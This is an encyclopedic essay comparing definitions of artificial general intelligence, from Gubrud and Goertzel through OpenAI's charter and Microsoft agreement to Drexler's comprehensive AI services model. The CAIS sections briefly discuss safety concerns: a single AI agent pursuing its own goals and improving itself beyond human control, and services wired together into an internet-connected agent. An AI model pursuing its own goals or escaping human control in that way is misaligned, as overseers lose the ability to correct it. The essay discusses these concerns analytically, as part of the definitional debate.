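# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: one unified agent or a collection of task-competent systems

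## What the term AGI was coined to name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. Nearly everyone who uses the term would accept that definition, but they disagree about almost everything more exact, including how broad the ability must be, which humans set the standard, and whether a single system must have all of it. On one view, AGI exists once there is a program for every useful task that does it about as well as an ordinary person, even if no single program can do more than a few tasks. On a rival view, only a single system with the whole range of abilities counts as AGI, and some who hold this view also require the system to be an agent with its own motives and emotions.

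The usual opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system that can do only one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues (2011) point out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by people. They say the same of Watson, the IBM question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To use Watson's technology in health care or a call centre, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and have people score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new sort of task.

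A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take questions about almost anything.

### The return to a general goal

Researchers have pursued general machine intelligence since the field began in the 1950s, when they set out to build thinking machines with the capacity of the human mind. A few projects tried to do this directly. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, split a goal such as solving a puzzle into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing from doing so. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel attribute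 the narrow range of problems it could handle to its rigidity. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project also aimed at general machine intelligence and fell short.

Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that most of the field turned to specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s. There was a respectable case for this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a standard textbook, praised the new habit of building on existing theories, backing claims with theorems or rigorous experiments, and working on real applications instead of toy problems. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, quote that verdict and reply that the gains came with a serious drawback. The field had broken into fragments that nobody could easily combine into a coherent system.

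Pennachin and Goertzel argue that separately built parts might not fit together, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Progress on separate pieces, in their view, therefore contributes less to the whole than most researchers assumed. They had no working alternative, and they conceded that none of the AGI projects they described had been very successful.

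Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase." Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who worked in AI at the time, complains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term AGI arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She adds that some narrow goals, such as game playing, later helped the whole field advance. Language models give this objection some weight. Their basic training consists of one specific task, predicting the next word, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that this task requires considerable knowledge of the world.

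### The name

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. The paper's examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. The definition does not require consciousness or any other competence that the job does not call for.

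That use did not spread, and the phrase was later coined again. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling a book of papers on general-purpose AI in 2001. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so around 2002 Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the term was not an especial favourite, but the alternatives were worse. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, implied that all other programs were weak, which was a poor description of Deep Blue. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines really have minds. (Goertzel (2007) believes Kurzweil coined the opposite term, "narrow AI".) Goertzel heard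 about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The book came out in 2006. In May of that year, around 40 researchers met in Washington for a workshop on AGI. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007) collects the workshop's papers. A series of conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. According to Wang, the people involved did not agree on what AGI was or how to build it, but they shared the opinion that researchers should study intelligence as a many-sided whole.

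This looseness is understandable given that Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote in the preface to *Artificial general intelligence* that they were naming a previously unnamed body of work. A research programme can proceed without a criterion for what counts as AGI, but a claim that AGI has arrived needs one. The early texts also disagree on what that criterion would be. Gubrud wanted a replacement for human brains at work and did not require an inner life, while Pennachin and Goertzel described a program with thoughts and feelings of its own.

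### One general ability or several

Goertzel liked the name partly because it recalls the g factor in psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general ability, which he called g and considered biological. IQ tests are attempts to measure it.

Later psychologists worried about this because one person's skill can vary a good deal from field to field, and two people with the same overall score can have quite different strengths. Howard Gardner built a theory of multiple intelligences around this unevenness. Instead of a single number, it gives each person a profile across eight kinds of intelligence, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and told Scientific American that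 there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Gopnik's reason is that abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, but the same rapid change makes them poor long-term planners.

Even the people who named AGI accepted much of this. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do far better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. They conclude that human intelligence is "not all that general" and relies heavily on specialised circuitry for situations that were common during human evolution.

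The argument over AGI loosely resembles the one in psychology. Someone who thinks of intelligence as one capacity will look for one system that has it, while someone who thinks of it as a bundle of skills will more readily accept a collection of programs. But g summarises a correlation found in humans, and machines need not show it. Deep Blue, for example, played chess at the level of a world champion and could do nothing else. Gardner's theory gives little support to the collection view either, since all eight intelligences belong to one person, who can use several of them in the same conversation.

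### Four choices in any definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Robots then kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs while computers got better at mathematics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world as a result. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then anything a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, instead selects tasks by their market value, using the phrase "most economically valuable work" in its charter.

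A definition also needs a human standard for the machine to meet. This could be the average person, a skilled worker or the best expert alive, and the gaps between them are wide. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a program could easily beat the average adult at it and still be of no use to a lawyer. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems in levels instead of choosing a single standard. To reach their "emerging" level, a system need only equal or slightly beat an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks.

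Competence, which is what a system can do now, differs from learning ability, which is how well it gains new competence. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, distinguished the two in a 2005 article that Adams and colleagues quote. He held that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He argued for building a general-purpose, "educable" system that could learn any of these jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each one. An employer might not notice the difference until a new kind of job came along. The distinction applies to people too. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, points out that teenagers now pass calculus classes that were beyond anyone a few hundred years ago, and that this does not show they are more intelligent than their ancestors.

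Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, believe that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that others later weakened it to mean benchmark scores or economic output. The early texts only partly support this. In a 2007 passage quoted in Wang's introduction, Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI needs the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". But the economic reading is as old as the phrase. In 1997, Gubrud defined AGI by its power to replace people at work, although the definition also required the ability to acquire general knowledge.

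The remaining choice is what counts as "the system", on which those who require one unified agent disagree with those who would accept a collection. A box could hold a chess engine, a translator and a driving program, each better than most people at its job. If generality is measured by counting tasks, the box is more general than any program inside it, and ten thousand more programs would make the count very large. But a person still has to pick the right program each time, and the programs share nothing. If a passenger says in Portuguese, "Take the road by the river," the translator produces a correct English sentence, but the car stays on its old route because nothing connects the translator to the driving program.

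One could add a dispatcher that reads each request and passes the pieces to the right programs. It is then unclear whether the box has become one system or is still a collection of specialized programs. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers believe nobody can get a general-purpose system by simply bundling special-purpose ones. That is a prediction about engineering, and it doesn't settle what to call a bundle that worked.

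Current AI products blur the boundary further because they come in layers. A model is the trained program, which takes an input such as text and produces an output. A tool is a program or device that a person or model uses for a particular job, such as a calculator or a search engine. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on what came before.

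Changing only the harness, the software around a model, can greatly change a result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Which score counts as Astra's depends on whether the surrounding software is part of the system. Some achievements also involve more than one model. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and its researchers then used Astra to formalise and verify it. In the same month, September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman,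 the president of OpenAI, declared that AGI was here without naming a definition.

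## AGI as a set of tools that each match an average person

Under the toolset definition, AGI exists when, for every useful task, some available tool does it at least as well as an average person. The tools can be unrelated and come from different companies, and each can be useless outside its own task.

A stricter definition, the single-system form, requires that there is one system that, for every useful task, performs at least as well as an average person. The toolset form differs only in putting "for every" before "there is", which lets a tester choose a different tool for each task. In the single-system form, the tester must choose one system for all the tasks.

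Let T be the set of useful tasks and S the set of available systems. Let q(s, t) be how well system s does task t, and a(t) how well an average person does it. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

Toolset form: ∀t ∈ T ∃s ∈ S: q(s, t) ≥ a(t)

Single-system form: ∃s ∈ S ∀t ∈ T: q(s, t) ≥ a(t)

Suppose that there are only three useful tasks and that an average person scores 100 on each. Four programs are on sale, with these invented scores:

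| Program | Translating | Bookkeeping | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| Bookkeeper | 10 | 140 | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| General assistant | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Together, the systems in the table meet the toolset definition, because every task has at least one system that scores 100 or more. No system meets the single-system definition, which requires a score of at least 100 on every task. The general assistant comes closest, but it adds nothing to the toolset because for each task there is a specialist that scores higher.

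A program that scored 100 or more in all three columns would meet both definitions, since it could serve as the tool for each task. But a set of tools can meet the toolset definition even if no single program in it scores 100 in every column. AGI in the toolset sense can therefore arrive before AGI in the single-system sense, but never after it. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes that one AI system could write a bedtime story about your children and another could beat anyone at the board game Go, but no single system at the time could do both.

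The contrast depends on how one counts tasks and systems. If the three jobs in the table counted as one task, "running a small export business", none of the four programs could do it, and the toolset would fail too. If the three specialists in one box counted as a single system, that system would score 130, 140 and 110 and pass the stricter test. Neither way of counting is obviously right. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social network. One could describe its use as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token" (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the model looks more or less general depending on the label.

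### Surveys, interviews and the employment test

Few people state the toolset definition in exactly this form, but some come close. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 AI researchers, includes a similar milestone, the time when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the wording starts with the occupation, a separate machine for each one would be enough. The milestone sets a higher standard than the toolset definition, which only requires machines to match an average person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey, kept the plural "unaided machines" and asked respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

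In an older questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required a single system to have broad competence. They defined a high-level machine intelligence as "one that can carry out most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) restates this definition with "systems" in place of "one", so many machines might meet the requirement together.

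The best-known ancestor of the toolset view is Nils Nilsson's employment test, from a 2005 article that tied human-level AI to the jobs people do for pay. Nilsson meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Nilsson's lecture slides compare the two tests and list sample jobs, including convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, the last of which a program that works only through a keyboard could not do.

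Nilsson returned to the test in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, part of a series of email interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted with AI researchers from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Kruel asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence. Nilsson replied that human intelligence has so many sides that the question needed splitting up. AI was probably already better than many translators, Nilsson said, and was ahead of people at chess, calculus and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Nilsson instead answered the question of when AI will be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, giving 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%.

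No single program had all the skills on Nilsson's list, so he was treating separate programs as progress on the same scale. The employment test therefore permits a collection as a measure of progress, but not as a research plan, because the 2005 article recommended building one system that could learn any of the jobs. The test's difficulty also depends on whether one machine has to do all the jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. That ranking is plausible for a single machine, but a collection might pass the employment test one job at a time without containing any machine that could complete a degree.

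In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona said the lesson of sixty years of AI was that "generality is hard, specialization is easy." Cohen saw little reason to want complete, autonomous machine scientists and expected decades of assistants and parts of the scientific process instead. Cohen was predicting something like the toolset, but did not propose calling it AGI. Pei Wang, answering the same question about AI "roughly as good as humans" at science and programming, took the phrase to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if its capabilities differ. By that standard, a set of tools could match people at every task and still not qualify.

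### The economic case

If AGI matters because of its effect on wages, output and employment, then a collection of narrow programs that together cover all the work matters about as much as one program that covers it. A publisher deciding whether to keep paying a translator will compare the translator's price and quality with those of translation software, and will not care whether the software can do anything else. The same goes for bookkeeping and every other task that people buy separately.

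Economists often define AGI with its effects on labour in mind. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks as crucial because it would make it possible to replace labour widely. *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022) quotes Erik Brynjolfsson on the political effect: as machines become better substitutes for workers, the workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Brynjolfsson was writing about human-like AI, but workers would lose bargaining power in the same way if drivers and clerks were replaced by two very different machines.

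The toolset definition also avoids any dispute about what intelligence is. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks "general intelligence" refers to nothing real, and has compared it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. The blogger 4gravitons, in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, has a lot of sympathy for this view but thinks AGI still makes sense as a product, like the word processor. Processing words is not one scientific capability, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and it transformed work that once employed many typists. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that covers enough tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

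That argument mostly supports the toolset definition, but 4gravitons writes of "a machine", singular, because many intellectual tasks seem to come bundled together. A secretary in 1960 typed letters, but also knew which letters could wait and who was not speaking to whom. Separate tools for typing, filing and scheduling could each outperform the average person without replacing the secretary. The economic case is therefore strongest for tasks that people can buy one at a time.

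Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, writes that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did before, so measuring AI on human tasks may be a poor guide to its usefulness. A warehouse designed around robots might not need half the tasks its workers used to do. Even a complete table of tasks could then predict employment poorly, although that is the main reason for making the table.

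### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" could refer to a collection in which one system does the accounts and another the legal work. It could also refer to a class of systems that each do most work, just as "submarines are vessels that travel under water" describes each submarine. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the charter to require that, for almost any job, an employer would prefer an AI to a human. Under that reading, the employer could prefer a different AI for each job.

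"Highly autonomous" is the more restrictive part of the charter's definition. A translation program that waits for someone to paste in a text can be a good tool, but it is hardly autonomous. The charter may therefore allow a collection of systems but exclude many of the tools that the toolset definition would include.

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft was clearer about the number of systems. It became public as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, a trial over OpenAI's future. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes it as defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. On its face, this wording excludes a collection of systems.

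Under a provision known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition than the charter's. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls this, if the report is true, a significant departure from OpenAI's earlier definition.

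Because the threshold counts total profits, regardless of how many systems earned them, any collection of systems could meet it, but it seems that a single narrow system could too. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that, if money measures generality, then Aladdin, the trading system of the investment company BlackRock, should count as much more general than a language model, and so probably should the algorithms behind Google's AdSense advertising service. They note that Aladdin managed $21.6 trillion in assets in 2020 and that Google's advertising revenue was about $238 billion in 2023. The Aladdin figure is weak evidence, since assets under management are not earnings. The advertising figure is better evidence. Although it is revenue rather than profit and covers more than AdSense, it shows that one line of business can bring in sums on this scale without doing most human work.

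The objection is decisive against profit as the only test. It is weaker against the agreement itself, because the profit requirement was apparently added to another condition. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also produce the returns. An advertising system would fail the first condition. But the combined test could exclude systems that did nearly all human work, if competition kept their prices too low for large profits.

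The clause did not last. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until an expert panel verified AGI. In February 2026, the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. On April 27, 2026, they published new terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone.

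### Which tasks are useful

The word "useful" ties the toolset definition to a market that AI is changing. If software does all bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping may drop off a list of economically valuable work, and people may start selling new services. If the list keeps updating this way, it could consist mostly of work that machines still do badly, and AGI would then stay out of reach however much machines improved.

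One reply is to fix the list at a date, such as all the work that people did for pay in 2020. This keeps the test stable, but the list becomes outdated. It also doesn't settle how to count jobs, which readers of Nilsson's interview discussed in the comments. One said that if "hold this door open" is a job, existing computers might already do 80% of jobs, possibly while switched off. Another asked how to weight jobs. If every job counts equally, AI has to be able to floss horses' teeth even if only one person is paid to do it. If jobs are weighted by the number of people doing them, the weights change as machines take over the work.

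Weighting tasks by hours worked or wages paid at a fixed date seems the most sensible choice for the toolset definition, because it matches the economic reason for the definition. It would also mean softening "every useful task" to "nearly all useful work", as Nilsson and OpenAI did in different ways. The difference between having a tool for each task and having one tool for all of them would matter just as much after that change.

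### Average among whom

The average adult is a very low standard for translation, the first column of the table above, because most people cannot translate at all. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes the same point with an imaginary AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The AI's creators explain that it is human-level AI, and that most people can't do those things either.

The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes a serious argument for the low standard. It objects that many definitions require an AGI to do whatever any human can do, which in practice means having the abilities of a genius. Nearly all people would fail that test, even though people are the standard example of general intelligence. This is a good objection when the question is whether one system is generally intelligent. But nobody claims that a set of separate tools is intelligent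 in the way that a person is, so the argument does little to support an average-person standard for the toolset.

In economic terms, the relevant comparison is with people who do the job, since, as Todd points out, employers hire specialists rather than randomly selected humans. A commenter on the essay suggests a compromise, the median person after a month of training. That would work for chess, which most people could learn to play passably in a month, but not for surgery.

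If each tool is instead compared with the average person who does that job, the whole set can do far more than any human being. It equals the average surgeon at surgery, the average translator at translation, and so on through every occupation. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes "human-level AI", which it measures against a well-educated individual, from "economy-level AI". When the standard is the average practitioner, the toolset definition describes economy-level AI.

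*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more radical criticism that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. This is a problem for a theoretical definition of intelligence. It is less of a problem when AGI is defined as a set of tools that each match an average person, because an economist can compare each tool with the people who now do the same job, using the equipment they now have.

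### The person who picks the tool

A set of tools can cover every task on the list while people still choose each tool and carry the results from one to the next. Todd argues that AI with a narrower range than a human's remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas AI that could do almost everything could act as an independent agent and would be more like an addition to the labour force. If that is right, the economic case for the toolset is incomplete, because two countries with equally good tools for every task could have quite different wages, depending on whether the tools still needed people to run them.

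Defenders of the definition can answer that choosing and connecting tools is useful work, which companies pay dispatchers and project managers to do. "Every useful task" includes their tasks, so a set with no tool for dispatching does not yet qualify. This reply is good but incomplete, because a dispatching program could exist without anyone having connected it to the other tools. Once somebody connects it, the collection routes its own work, which is more than the toolset definition requires.

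Testing whole jobs instead of tasks would also narrow the gap. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if someone hires it without learning that it is an AI and it does the job. An employee has to find the right file and notice when something has gone wrong, so an agent that passed would need less supervision than a tool. A different agent could still pass the test for each job.

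### What the definition includes and excludes

Under the toolset definition, a search engine, a chess program and a self-driving car all count towards AGI, even if each can do nothing else. A broad language model also counts, for whichever tasks it does well enough. The tools can work in any way internally, and they don't need goals, feelings or a shared memory.

The toolset definition is demanding in that it includes physical work. Cleaning hotel rooms is useful, so a world with superb software but no competent cleaning robot would not have AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, deliberately leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills. The toolset definition also counts only what a system can already do, so a system that could learn any job in a week, but had not yet learned one, would not count for any of them.

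The definition also does not require the tools to handle work that does not exist yet. If new tasks could be added to the list of useful ones, AGI could exist one year and not the next, because people had begun paying for something that no tool can do.

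## AGI as a pool of AI services that coordinates itself

In a stronger form of the collection view, AI systems coordinate themselves, dividing up work and passing tasks to one another without a person choosing the tool. In the best-known version, some of the systems also build new ones for tasks that none of them can do yet. This form is meant to fix two weaknesses of a plain toolset, which may depend on people to connect its tools and may be unable to do new kinds of work.

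That version is called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The engineer Eric Drexler developed it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in response to debates about AI safety, in which many people pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself until it outperforms humans at everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that this picture was modeled too closely on the human mind, the only high-level intelligence anyone had seen. He suggested starting from how people make AI, through research and development, and what it then does, which is perform tasks.

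### Services instead of minds

In Drexler's model, a service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Shah (2019), in a summary titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, adds that a service delivers "bounded results" using bounded resources in bounded time. The standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need broad knowledge of history and chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated the text. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler compared such a translator to a mathematical function that takes one string of characters and returns another. He did not consider it an agent, however broad its knowledge.

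Some services are agents, such as a self-driving car, which has to plan and act. Drexler treats these agents as products the pool can supply when a client wants one, without the pool itself having to be an agent. He avoided the term AGI because, he said in the talk, people who use it mean an AGI agent. The C in CAIS stands for "comprehensive" and "does the work of the G in AGI."

Drexler holds that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and that a pool of specialised services can supply this ability. Making a new service is itself a task, so the pool can include services that make new ones for tasks it doesn't yet cover.

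Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan, and no existing service can do it. One service asks the doctors what they need, another proposes designs, and others train a program and test it on old scans. Once the program is in use, other services monitor its mistakes and prepare an upgrade. All of these steps are on Drexler's list of development tasks. None of the development services can read the scan, but together they can produce a program that can. The program need not keep learning after release, because Drexler separates the ability to learn from the ability to perform.

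AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing networks and testing them, so the pool could gradually take over its own development. Better tools would then help make better tools, without any one program having to rewrite itself. Drexler argues that the services that build services can develop one another, so the regress of what builds them is "loopy, not infinite."

### How a task reaches the right service

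A pool with millions of services needs some way to find the right one. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar vectors. A common measure of how well two vectors match is cosine similarity:

sim(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

Here t is the vector for the task, s is the vector for a service, t · s is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), and |t| and |s| are their lengths. The formula gives 1 if the vectors point the same way and a value close to 0 if the task and the service have nothing in common.

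In an invented example with only two numbers, the first stands for translation and the second for law. Translating a contract is (1, 1). A general translator is (1, 0), a contract-drafting program is (0, 1), and a legal translator is (1, 0.8). The general translator and the drafting program each have a similarity of about 0.71 to the task. The legal translator has a similarity of 0.99, so it is assigned the task. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, which they learn in training.

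Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. If no tile covers a task, the pool passes it to a service that develops other services. This service covers a wide range of tasks but is slow, because it has to gather data and train a system first. A further fallback could be still broader and more expensive systems that carry out AI research.

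Searching a large pool this way seems feasible. Drexler mentions an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But a poor shopping recommendation does little harm, and a shopper wants one item at a time. A request to design a spacecraft has to be split into hundreds of parts before they can be matched to services, and the parts have to fit together at the end.

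His evidence for the division of labour is a translation model in which a managing component sent pieces of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks, known as experts. The experts specialised during training, although the developers had not programmed them to. This is good evidence that specialisation helps, but weaker evidence for a pool of independent services, because the developers trained the managing component and the experts together as parts of one model.

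### General ability "in aggregate"

According to Drexler, it would be natural to call a coordinated pool of AI resources general, high-level AI if its members could do four things "in aggregate":

- carry out theoretical physics and biomedical research
- offer a general-purpose conversational interface through which people can discuss AI tasks
- discuss and implement designs for self-driving cars, spacecraft and AI systems
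- effectively automate the development of the next generation of AI systems that design AI

He argues that none of this differs fundamentally from translating languages, learning games, driving cars or designing neural networks. Systems that few people regard as minds were already doing those things in 2019.

"In aggregate" means that no single member of the pool has to do everything on the list, and "coordinated" excludes a set of unconnected programs. The list sets a standard far above the average person, who cannot do theoretical physics or design a spacecraft, so it is best read as describing something that would clearly count as AGI, not the minimum that would. The final item, developing better AI, matters most to the model because a pool that could do this could fill its own gaps. Drexler concludes that a broad, integrated pool of services that can extend itself "in itself constitutes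 general artificial intelligence."

### Why many agents are not one agent

Drexler gives two arguments against regarding a pool with all these abilities as one very large agent, even if every member is a rational agent.

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent has consistent preferences and chooses whatever it ranks highest. But there is no standard way to combine several agents' rankings into one. Suppose that three services vote on plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the last ranks them Z, X, Y. Although each ranking is consistent and has a best plan, the group has none, because two of the three services prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

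Drexler considers the other argument more fundamental. Someone dealing with a set of agents can choose which of them to talk to. A client could ask one service to design a bridge and then take the design to a competing service that looks for faults, without involving the designer. Treating the two services as a single entity assumes that the client can't do this. A model with that restriction has a different structure from one without it, so a set of agents is not equivalent to a single agent.

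This is right about a pool that is open to its clients. But a company could easily make the conversational interface on Drexler's list the only way into the pool. A customer would then be in much the same position as someone dealing with a single agent, although the developers could still test each service separately. The difference between a pool and a single agent therefore depends partly on how people build the pool and who can use its services directly.

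The argument also leaves open whether the pool is one *system*. A company is still one company even if a caller can reach its sales department without going through its legal department. Drexler accepts that someone could combine services into a unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge in a pool without anyone intending it.

### Would one agent do better?

Shah, an AI safety researcher, found much of the model plausible but expected a single agent to outperform the pool at most tasks once someone could build one. Shah based this on recent work in computer vision and language processing, where researchers had built systems from separate, hand-designed parts, then found that training one network to do the whole job worked better. Shah thought structured collections would come first, because they need less computing power, and that more unified systems would gradually replace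 them.

In emails that Shah posted with permission, Drexler called the supposed advantage of a single agent an "illusion of simplicity," because putting a complicated mechanism inside a closed box only makes it look simple. In the 2018 talk, Drexler also asked what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would regard that as one task. This objection is weaker now, because developers of language models have found that training a system to predict the next word in a vast amount of text teaches it a good deal of chemistry and Greek, though not how to control a tennis-playing robot.

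A commenter on Shah's summary imagined an intermediate arrangement, in which a language service feeds its output to an autocorrect program, a text classifier and a translator. Each could send information about its errors back to the language service, so all of them would improve together. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared parts to become harder for people to interpret.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and took part in the same discussion, thought the services might not stay separate for long. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, connect both to the internet, and have an AGI agent almost as soon as the services existed. Shah replied that Drexler would probably not call this an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the combination as a whole towards a long-term goal, and what it did would depend on what people asked for. This distinction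 is reasonable, but it may make little difference to someone who just wants one system that can act with broad competence.

Another participant asked whether the model assumes a generally intelligent system, namely the service that creates other services. Shah answered that such a service could have deep and broad knowledge but could not do every task itself. To edit genomes, for example, it would have to create another service that learns how. Shah's answer holds if generality means being able to do many things now, but it fits less well with Drexler's own statement that general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a single program that could develop any service would seem to be an AGI by itself.

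Drexler can reply that the ability to develop services would also be spread across many services, such as those that consult clients, design systems and test them. He describes this ability as a "pool of functionality" rather than a thing or an agent. The reply is consistent, but it makes CAIS partly a prediction about engineering. If one program turned out to be the best designer, tester and consultant, people would have little reason other than safety to keep the jobs separate.

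### The arrival of language models

Drexler reviewed the report after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his case that a single broad system would be harder to build, though he did not think it settled the matter. He also thought people would probably build general agents, even though services made such agents less valuable.

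He still believed the abstract model fit reality well. General ability had turned out to make specialisation easier. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and the resulting services are often cheaper and more reliable.

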